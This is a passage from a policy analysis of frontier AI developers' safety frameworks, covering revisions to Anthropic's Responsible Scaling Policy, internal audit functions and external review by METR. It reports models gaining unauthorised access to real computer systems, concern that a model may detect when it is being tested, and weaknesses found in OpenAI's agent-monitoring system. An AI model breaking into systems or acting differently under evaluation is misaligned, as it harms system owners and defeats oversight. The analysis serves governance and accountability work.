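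Companies already act faster when something goes visibly wrong. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had already made and its plans for an independent review by METR. But an incident prompts this kind of review only when someone notices it, and a skipped test may cause no visible harm for months.

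A short check after each major release would cover much of the gap. Within a few days, someone outside the testing team could confirm that the required tests were done, the right people approved the release, and the promised safeguards were switched on. The yearly review could then focus on patterns and repairs. This is a good time for Anthropic to try such checks, because the pause in general releases that Eadicicco reported on November 30 gives a reviewer time to examine the year's decisions before the next advanced model goes on sale.

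## Do policy revisions strengthen or weaken the commitments?

A company that can rewrite its safety framework can avoid breaking a burdensome commitment by changing it before it applies. Even a thorough compliance review will then find no breach, and the only deterrent is whatever criticism and internal argument the revision causes. But companies also need to revise their frameworks, because they wrote the early ones with little idea of which tests and safeguards would work.

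### Who can change a framework?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record the differences in a changelog, so a change could take effect without advance notice. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to publish a change before it took effect, though a single day's notice would have been enough.

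Anthropic also publishes a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for most versions. There is none for version 3.0, the largest revision, probably because almost everything changed. The logs can also be incomplete. Besides small edits, Anthropic's website lists two changes to the policy's text for April 2, 2026, but the changelog inside the policy lists three. The website omits a change to internal feedback on Risk Reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had assigned this feedback to "separate internal reviewers", but the current text no longer requires the reviewers to be separate.

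At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and advises leadership on them, much as it does for releases. California's SB 53 gives large developers 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and their reasons. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the rule may not cover changes to the RSP.

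### What Anthropic removed and added in February 2026

Anthropic used to organise its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025, is meant to stop ordinary criminals from stealing a model and to stop people with basic scientific training from using one to make biological weapons. ASL-4 security would have to stop hackers working for governments.

In version 2.2, Anthropic pledged not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. For ASL-3, it said explicitly that it would pause training if a model became capable enough to need ASL-3 security before that security was ready. For higher levels, readers had to infer a pause from the general pledge.

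Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed several commitments:

- The general pledge went, and with it the implied promise to pause.
- Security against government hackers became a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic no longer promises to meet alone.
- Anthropic no longer has to write an "affirmative case" once a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher. This document would have explained how the company had reduced the risk from models with harmful goals to an acceptable level.
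- Nuclear and radiological weapons disappeared from the list of risks, as did an ongoing assessment of cyberattacks. GovAI found no explanation for this in the new policy.

In return, Anthropic added the Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports, which also cover some models that only its staff can use. It also promised to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at a similar cost. It kept its ASL-3 protections.

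Some smaller changes affected accountability directly. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to share deployment decisions with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". Since version 3.0 they have had to share them promptly after approving a Risk Report, so the directors lost their guaranteed advance notice. Anthropic also dropped a promise to periodically publish information about internal reports of noncompliance, but it gave staff a choice of people to report noncompliance to.

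The Roadmap is also easier to change than the policy. The RSP doesn't require the board to approve new goals or deadlines, although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes how Anthropic finished a report on data retention and then decided against setting a dated follow-up goal, because it thought other internal processes would create enough pressure. That may be true, but the decision leaves outsiders without a deadline they can check.

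### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If one careful company pauses while others carry on, it argues, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

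Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

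Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not reached the higher danger thresholds. Admitting that one had would have forced Anthropic to pause, and he saw little benefit to anyone else in that. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

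This deserves weight because an insider is admitting that a strict rule put pressure on the company's risk assessments. That pressure would be greatest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company in that position can easily convince itself that the less burdensome answer is right.

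Under the new policy, Anthropic still has an incentive to understate a model's capabilities, though a weaker one. If it concludes that a model is "highly capable", meaning roughly that it could automate AI research, it may have to commission an external review and do more to match careful competitors. These requirements are much less burdensome than a long pause.

The old policy already had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protections, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Karnofsky preferred to revise the policy openly because he thought using this clause at the last moment would teach other companies to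 scrap promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

### The case against the change

The old pledge made it embarrassing to release a dangerous model. GovAI argues that without it, Anthropic is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a striking public signal that the company thought the danger was real. A Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention.

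There is also the damage to trust. Many people had understood the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for this impression. Readers now have less reason to rely on the commitments that replaced it, and other developers could cite Anthropic when they weaken their own. (SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks, had already called the October 2024 revision a step backwards.)

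GovAI also thinks Anthropic could have promised more without its competitors' cooperation, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. This is the strongest criticism of the rewrite, because the collective-action argument explains why Anthropic would not pause alone but not why it should stop telling its directors about deployments in advance.

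Chris Painter, METR's policy director, reviewed an early draft. He told TIME that the change showed Anthropic needed "to shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities (quoted in Slashdot, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

GovAI's first reaction to Anthropic's new policy was negative, but it ended up cautiously in favour. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and it preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. It thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how other companies responded.

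Nine months later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model to address security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. He also urged the federal government to require pauses in training, which partly answers GovAI's complaint that Anthropic was doing too little to promote regulation.

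The delay is good evidence that Anthropic can still hold back a model without the old pledge, but weaker evidence that the pledge was unnecessary. The company paused general releases, whereas the old rule could also have stopped training, and a pause under that rule would have had to last until the required safeguards were in place. Now Anthropic decides when to pause and how much progress is enough to resume.

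### Excluding sophisticated insiders

A smaller revision in May 2025 looks worse. ASL-3 security was supposed to protect model weights from theft, including by employees. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14 it excluded all sophisticated insiders, which it defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard still covered other employees, who would have had much more trouble stealing the weights.

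Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before having to meet it. On May 22, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3.

Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a jailbreak (a way of tricking the model into ignoring its restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees could steal the weights. This is a reasonable argument about likelihood, but one employee who stole and published the weights could give everyone access at once.

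Karnofsky's account makes the timing harder to excuse. He writes that some people at Anthropic had thought the aim was to stop even technically sophisticated staff with authorised access, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic might have been right to change the standard, but it could have released the model and openly reported that it had missed the broader target. Instead it described the change as a minor revision to a footnote.

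### Clauses about competitors

Other companies also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is careless. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and establish that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

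Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presents some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company warns that its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do. Meta's 2025 framework reserves its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model might avoid that level if a competitor's model could already enable the same attack.

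OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these, but they may not prevent safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. OpenAI could argue that lowering its own figure to 60% would add little danger, because a determined attacker would use the rival's model anyway. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would determine how safe the others had to be.

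The argument is much weaker for models that act against their developers' wishes. An attacker needs only one model with poor safeguards, so a second may add little risk. But a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous even if another company has already lost control of one.

Anthropic's current clauses about competitors mostly call for caution. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed those safeguards, and to delay until it can. Both promises depend on information that Anthropic may never have, because companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Karnofsky himself thinks this part of the policy, as written,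 has small downsides and small benefits.

### Which revisions tightened accountability?

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 | RSP 2.0 lengthens the testing interval, but expands the RSO's duties and adds outside expert input | Mixed |
| March 31, 2025 | RSP 2.1 adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
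| April 15, 2025 | OpenAI adds Safeguards Reports and a clause about careless competitors | Mixed |
| May 14, 2025 | RSP 2.2 excludes sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Looser |
| February 24, 2026 | RSP 3.0 drops the implied pledge to pause and adds Risk Reports and the Roadmap | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
| April 2, 2026 | RSP 3.1 clarifies the AI research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Mostly neutral |
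| April 29, 2026 | RSP 3.2 lets the LTBT request external reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| May 26, 2026 | RSP 3.3 redefines the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| July 8, 2026 | RSP 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose redactions, but gives fewer staff the full Risk Reports | Mixed |

The clearest improvement is version 3.2, because until then Anthropic had only to consult the LTBT about who would review a Risk Report.

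The revisions of May and July 2026 changed the definition of the threshold for novel weapons, which now covers more weapons but requires a more capable model. In February, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help create a novel weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. The current threshold includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a scarce, world-leading specialist.

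In July, Anthropic also settled a question about when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace, but Anthropic would not consider this a dramatic acceleration, because overall progress is no faster than before. It reasons that the trend might simply continue. That is defensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it also postpones the point at which an external review can become compulsory. (A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold.)

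The same revision narrowed access to the unredacted Risk Reports, which Anthropic had previously promised to share with all staff with regular clearance. This is understandable because the company has grown and some of the information is very sensitive, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

### A test for telling learning from retreat

When a revision loosens a rule, outsiders can ask whether the company made the change before or after the old rule would have applied, whether it explained the change, and whether anyone outside the company approved it.

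A revision made after a company has missed a requirement, such as the longer testing interval that followed Anthropic's 2024 self-review, may be an excuse. A revision made just before the company would have missed the requirement can be worse, because there is never a breach to report. Revisions are most reassuring when they come long before the rule would have constrained the company.

By this test, the May 2025 revision looks mostly like a retreat. Anthropic made it eight days before the release it affected and gave a short explanation in the changelog. The board had to approve it and consult the LTBT, but no outsider had to agree.

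The February 2026 rewrite does better. Karnofsky had pushed for it for a year, and he and Anthropic explained it at length. The thresholds that would probably have forced a pause still seemed some way off, although Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing them within two years. Painter saw a draft, but Anthropic did not need approval from him or anyone else outside the company.

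The timing still leaves some doubt. On February 10, Anthropic had written that it was getting harder to rule out the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold, on the same day staff began using an early version of the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence that the dates were connected. Crossing the old threshold would also have required fairly little extra work, since Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and had just published a report on its latest model's sabotage risk. But outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos Preview would have crossed it.

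Anthropic could remove much of this doubt by publishing any loosening of the RSP 90 days before it takes effect, and applying the old rule to models it releases in the meantime. That would have kept the broader insider standard in force for Claude Opus 4. The company sometimes needs to drop a harmful rule quickly, so the LTBT could have the power to waive the wait, provided it published its reasons.

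## Would an internal audit department make the reviews more reliable?

How reliable a compliance review is depends heavily on who does it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published little about who does theirs. Many large companies in other industries give this kind of work to an internal audit department, a team that tests whether the company's controls work and reports its findings to the board. Its members are there all year, and the company can show them secrets it would never send to an outsider, but they are judging their own employer.

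### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association, divides risk management into three "lines". Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that might help criminals write computer viruses.

1. The researchers and product managers who build the model are responsible for managing the danger. They test its hacking skills and train it to refuse harmful requests.
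2. A risk team advises the builders and challenges them. It might object that they gave the model too few attempts at each test.
3. Internal auditors check both groups. They might discover that the builders skipped a test and that the risk team let the release go ahead anyway, and they would tell the board.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how AI companies could use this model. The auditors matter most to outside directors, who otherwise depend on executives for information. The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, tells the directors how far they can trust the chief risk officer's assessment of how dangerous an AI system is.

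The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it, though the survey left out people who had never heard of it. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said the same, rising to 96% at financial institutions.

### Why the policy's owner cannot audit it

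"Internal audit" can loosely mean any check by a company's own staff, which would include Anthropic's 2024 self-review. In the stricter sense, an internal audit department is independent of senior management and answers to the board. One way to tell the difference is to ask who approves the team's work plan and who can dismiss its head. If the chief executive does both, the team will find it hard to report that the chief executive broke a rule.

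Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves releases, which is part of management's job, and oversees the policy, which is part of a risk team's job, so the RSO could not also be an independent auditor. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could not be one either. The legal department that runs OpenAI's yearly Framework Assessment is further from the decisions, but company lawyers normally work for the executives. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that the person responsible for a risk should not also carry out the board's oversight or the independent audit.

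Anthropic has a team whose job is to find ways the company's methods for controlling models could fail. That team reviewed the company's first report on sabotage risk in 2025. Such review is valuable, and the team's members probably understand the models better than most auditors would. However, they are researchers who examine technical claims, and Anthropic does not appear to have given them the job of checking whether executives followed the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

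### The case for internal audit, and its limits

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) argues mainly that AI companies have strong reasons to fool themselves about their safeguards, because a pause is so expensive. They may also follow a safety framework only superficially. Auditors could look for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading internal documents.

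Internal auditors could also ask whether the company's tests are any good. A company may never test for some dangerous abilities, or its laboratory results may not predict how a model behaves in the real world. Researchers who want to release their model may explain away a worrying score. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and auditors with enough technical skill could check for that.

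Schuett discusses the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, but admits that it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. The GPT-4 test in India is a better example. The directors learned in a hallway that the joint safety board's approval was missing. An auditor who compared a list of launches with the safety board's approvals would probably have found this out for them.

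Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. Auditors would be more independent than a manager, and sensitive information would stay inside the company. This would suit an Anthropic engineer who wants to complain about a release that the RSO approved.

Schuett concedes three limits:

- **Friction.** OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in that work, and fixing them could have added weeks or months.
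- **Capture.** Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper.
- **Dependence on individuals.** A department with weak or timid auditors may find very little, and few people know both AI and auditing.

Schuett argues that delays can be in a company's own interest, noting that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is weak because those were embarrassing factual errors, which a safety auditor might not have looked for. Still, a few weeks' delay seems reasonable if it means finding a serious flaw in a test for biological weapons.

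Capture is the more serious problem. If auditors have become too friendly with management, the board may trust a bad report because the auditors approved it, which could be worse than having no auditors. Schuett therefore recommends using outside auditors as well. They are harder for management to influence day to day, but they often lack context, see less confidential material and visit only occasionally.

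### Staffing, secrets and timing

Schuett left open how an AI company would set up such a department. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of staffing it.

| Staffing | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In-house | Auditors know the company and can work inside its security systems | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own homework |
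| Outsourced | The company gets experienced auditors quickly | It must share secrets with a firm that may also want to sell it consulting |
| Mixed | Employees handle the most sensitive material and specialists help with technical questions | It can become unclear who is responsible for a finding |

They favour employing a chief audit executive who can bring in specialists. This seems right for AI developers, because the executive reporting to the board would know the company well, and a cybersecurity expert could join for a single audit. The arrangement can also change as a company grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, then moved to a mixed team, and by 2024 did most of the work in-house.

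Auditors normally expect access to everything they need, but a stolen copy of a model's weights could be catastrophic. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access. General auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical specialists would examine weights, test results and security records in a "clean room", where they could not copy files or connect to an outside network and the company would log everything they did. The company could also limit the length of an auditor's access and the number of queries. OpenAI set such limits when it let Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inspect the private reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models.

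An audit is of little use if the auditors have too little access. If they see only the written policy, they can confirm that the company has a rule but not that anyone follows it. Auditing standards distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires enough good evidence to support the conclusion, from the weaker "limited assurance". A board that receives only limited assurance should ask what the auditors could not see.

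In other industries, auditors typically examine high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits things that change slowly, such as how the board oversees releases. They recommend more frequent audits for the riskiest areas, especially after an incident, and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

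Automated checks could run all the time. For 11 months, Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for some contractors' work. A program could have compared the conversations that were supposed to go through the filters with those that did, and alerted an auditor on the first day. But somebody would have had to include the contractors' conversations in the check, and an auditor would need to test the program from time to time.

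The auditors themselves need not cost much. An illustrative plan in the paper sets aside 100 days for auditing the tests of hacking ability, 100 for the filters that block dangerous answers, and 80 for the response to incidents. If these are days of one person's work, 280 days is a little more than one auditor could do in a year. The time researchers spend answering the auditors' questions could be the larger burden.

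### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company released eight models last year, and its safety framework required five tests for dangerous abilities before each release. The board wants to know whether staff finished all 40 tests in time.

The chief audit executive puts the question in the yearly audit plan, which the board approves. The auditors then write down what counts as a pass. A test is complete only if the team recorded a final result before the executives approved the release and tested the version that customers received. For each model, the auditors use the edition of the framework that applied when the executives approved its release.

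Next, the auditors ask whether the company's procedure could catch a missing test. They find that the release software requires a manager to tick a box saying that all tests are complete, but doesn't check for the results. This is a design weakness even if every manager has been honest, because one mistaken tick could let an untested model through.

**Operation.** The auditors compare the dates of all 40 tests with the dates of the approvals. Staff finished 36 on time and three late. The remaining test has the right date, but the digital fingerprint in its records does not match the released model's because the team had tested an earlier version.

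In interviews, staff explain that they were rushing to meet a customer's deadline. Messages from the time show that the risk team knew about two of the late tests and did not object. The auditors now have a finding about the risk team as well as the builders.

The report to the board might contain this entry:

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| What happened | The company released models without 4 of 40 required test results |
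| Why it matters | A dangerous ability could have reached customers before anyone knew about it |
| Recommendation | Make the software block a release unless it finds all five results for that exact version |
| Management's response | Agreed; complete by March 31 |
| Owner | Head of release engineering |

Management can reply to the finding but should not be able to remove it. In April the auditors try to release a dummy model with a missing result. If the software allows the release, they tell the board that the problem remains.

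When executives approved the releases, they did not know whether the four models would pass the right tests, so they could not justify the approvals by saying that all four passed later and nobody was in danger. The audit does not show whether the five tests could detect a dangerous model, which would take a separate audit by people with more technical knowledge. The board would still learn more from this audit than from Anthropic's 2024 self-review, because it would know how many tests the auditors had checked as well as how many had gone wrong.

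### Does internal audit work in other industries?

The evidence is thin. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk. There is some research on internal audit by itself. In a 2020 study, Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited parts of the same company. Managers of the audited parts perceived a larger fall in risk, though Schuett does not report how much larger.

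The study is weak evidence that internal audit makes companies safer. It sensibly compares units within one company, which share the same executives and many of the same rules, but the sample is small and it measured managers' opinions rather than accidents or losses. Auditors also tend to choose the riskiest units, and if a unit was having an unusually bad year, its risk would probably have fallen afterwards without an audit.

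Other research links internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. These findings are encouraging for simple questions, such as whether the right person signed an approval, but less relevant to whether a model could help make a biological weapon, because even experts may disagree about what a test result means.

Internal audit can find a problem without getting it fixed, as happened at the credit-reporting company Equifax. According to a US Senate subcommittee's 2019 investigation, the company's auditors reported in 2015 that it had more than 8,500 known but unpatched security vulnerabilities and that staff were not following its schedule for fixing them. Equifax did not do a follow-up audit, and several of the problems remained in 2017, when hackers used an unpatched flaw to steal the personal data of more than 140 million people.

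Gomez and colleagues use the same breach to argue that auditors should not rely on documents, because Equifax had risk registers and written procedures that looked sound. But the 2015 auditors had looked beyond the documents and found the real weakness. Their audit made it more likely that someone would notice violations of the company's rules, but did not do enough to raise the chance that someone would act on them. An AI company's board could reduce this problem by requiring a second test of every serious finding and asking the responsible executive to explain any missed deadline in person.

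### What would be harder at an AI company

An auditor needs a standard to compare a company against. Accountants have detailed standards for financial statements, but nobody has agreed on how many attempts a model should get at a hacking test, or how good a filter has to be. An auditor could therefore judge whether a company followed its own framework much more confidently than whether the framework was adequate. Even checking that a company followed its framework is difficult when the commitments are vague, since an auditor can't test whether a company took steps "as appropriate".

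The shortage of qualified people is probably easier to solve. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. A company could also move its own safety researchers into the audit team, but they should not audit tests they recently helped to design. Many audit tasks, such as checking the dates of 40 tests, need little specialist knowledge.

The speed at which AI risks change is a lasting problem for internal audit. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign by state-sponsored hackers in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An audit plan that the board approved that summer might have treated such attacks as a minor risk. Gomez and colleagues recommend updating the plan during the year, which takes far fewer resources than doing more audits because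 it mostly requires the chief audit executive's time.

### Which AI developers have one?

When Schuett argued for internal audit departments in 2024, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have one. Some now do, but there is little public evidence that these departments check whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

OpenAI is building an audit team "from the ground up", according to job advertisements online in July 2026. The most relevant role is the *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, whose duties include auditing model governance, "responsible AI" and human oversight. The *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* would cover areas including compliance programmes, while the *Finance & Operations Audit Leader* would concentrate on accounting, fraud and business operations. All three would help report to the board.

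This is good evidence that OpenAI wants auditors to look at some risks from AI. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI wants them to look at catastrophic risks, because none of the advertisements mentions the Preparedness Framework. A technology auditor could spend the whole year on privacy and cloud security without checking any test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI also wants the team to be both a "trusted advisor" to management and an independent source of assurance. Many audit departments do both, but an auditor who advised on a release procedure should let a colleague audit it.

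Anthropic's *Head of IT SOX*, a job advertisement from around April 2026, describes a role that reports to the company's Head of Internal Audit. SOX is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. The advertisement does not mention the RSP or tests for dangerous abilities. The person hired would also be responsible for both designing and implementing controls and testing them, which is hard to reconcile with an auditor's independence, although the company may give the two tasks to different members of the team.

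Another Anthropic advertisement, reposted on a job board, describes a security compliance team that turns legal and voluntary obligations into controls and works with Internal Audit. This team looks like the risk team in the three lines model. The advertisement does not make clear whether the voluntary obligations include the RSP. If they do, Anthropic would have much of the groundwork for an audit of the policy.

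Google and Microsoft already had internal audit departments in 2022. Schuett thought then that such teams at large technology companies often neglected the risks AI poses to society, and suggested giving that job to some of their existing auditors. They may have done so since. (The European Union's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assurance about severe risks, but lets them decide whether an audit department should provide it.)

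### Audit committees and financial reporting

Listed companies in the United States have an audit committee, made up of independent directors who oversee the accounts and the outside accountants. Having one is not evidence that anyone audits model safety. The committee might ask whether an unauthorised employee could change the sales figures, but would not ordinarily ask whether staff had finished a test of a model's hacking ability.

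Anthropic already reports to an audit committee on its financial controls, according to the SOX advertisement. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq and counts as a "controlled company" because its founders will hold most of the votes. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from some rules about independent directors, but not from having an independent audit committee. Going public will therefore strengthen the checks on Anthropic's accounts, but it won't necessarily add any checks on its safety decisions.

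Financial auditors examine who has access to a computer system, who approved each change and whether the logs are complete, to check that nobody can secretly alter the accounts. They could use nearly the same methods to check who can copy a model's weights or switch off a filter.

The findings should go to directors who understand them. At OpenAI the obvious recipient is the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release but has no publicly known staff of its own. Internal auditors could give it evidence that did not come from the executives who want to release the model. At Anthropic the board could also send safety findings to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can request an external review but need to know when to ask for one. Both companies could do this by changing the auditors' instructions, without a new law or a new committee.

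## What can external auditors and reviewers verify?

Even an excellent internal audit department works for the company it judges, so a sceptical public has limited reason to trust its findings. Outside organisations can be more convincing, but they can verify only what the company lets them see. METR, which has published the most work of this kind, advised Anthropic on its first safety policy and now examines several developers.

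### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "external evaluation" for three different jobs: testing what a model can do, reviewing the company's argument that the risk is acceptable, and auditing whether the company followed its own procedures.

| Job | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, ideally without its safeguards | That the model can do something dangerous | Whether it can do more than the tests showed |
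| Reviewing a risk argument | The unredacted report, the data behind it and staff who will answer questions | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Whether the company left evidence out |
| Auditing procedures | Dated records, system logs, interviews and each version of the policy | Whether staff did what the policy required | Whether the policy was good enough |

Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it through an API, the kind of connection that customers' software uses. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to quickly find an upper limit on its abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, and METR couldn't establish a limit because it didn't have enough hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based this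 judgment on trends in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic.

Testing can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer, but it is generally worse at showing that a model lacks one. A failed attempt may also mean that the testers gave the model poor tools or too little time.

A reviewer of a risk argument can catch mistakes that no test of the model would reveal. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued, based partly on a survey of how people used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) thought the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have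 disagreed based on the report alone.

In an earlier review, of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, METR (2026) instead worried most that the model might recognise when Anthropic was testing it.

There are hardly any public examples of the third job. Anthropic's yearly third-party compliance review would be one, but no findings from it are public. The closest example is an incident in which preparing for outside review exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to roughly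 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### When does Anthropic have to ask for a review?

Anthropic's policy makes an external review of a Risk Report compulsory only when two conditions hold at once:

1. The report covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic has to conclude that the model crosses its threshold for automating AI research.
2. The public version is "significantly redacted", so that somebody who read only that version could not meaningfully judge whether they agreed with the company.

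The first condition depends on Anthropic's own conclusion about its models, while the chief executive, the RSO, the board or the LTBT can each declare that the second holds. If Anthropic thinks a model falls just short of the threshold, it can publish a heavily redacted report without any outsider reading the full version. The LTBT can prevent this by requesting a review, but the policy allows that review to be private, so the public might never learn what the reviewers thought.

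Once a formal review begins, the reviewers have fairly strong rights. Anthropic can withhold material from them only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because the material is sensitive or might leak. It can redact much more from the public version, to protect trade secrets, public safety and privacy, so reviewers must assess whether those redactions are reasonable and whether any matter to their disagreements with the company. Reviewers cannot reveal confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

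This lets a reviewer tell the public that a hidden passage changed their mind without revealing what was in it. Anthropic describes the whole process as an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is much looser. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" seek an independent expert opinion on the evidence it receives. OpenAI also promises outside tests of a model's abilities or safeguards, but only if it decides that a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. An outsider would find it very hard to show that OpenAI had broken such a promise.

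The two companies differ less in practice than their policies suggest. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, also spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. They found some, according to a brief item accompanying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. At Anthropic, there is no public evidence that both conditions for a compulsory review have ever been met. Both companies have mostly invited outside reviewers voluntarily and could decline to do so in future.

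### The verdict can come after the decision

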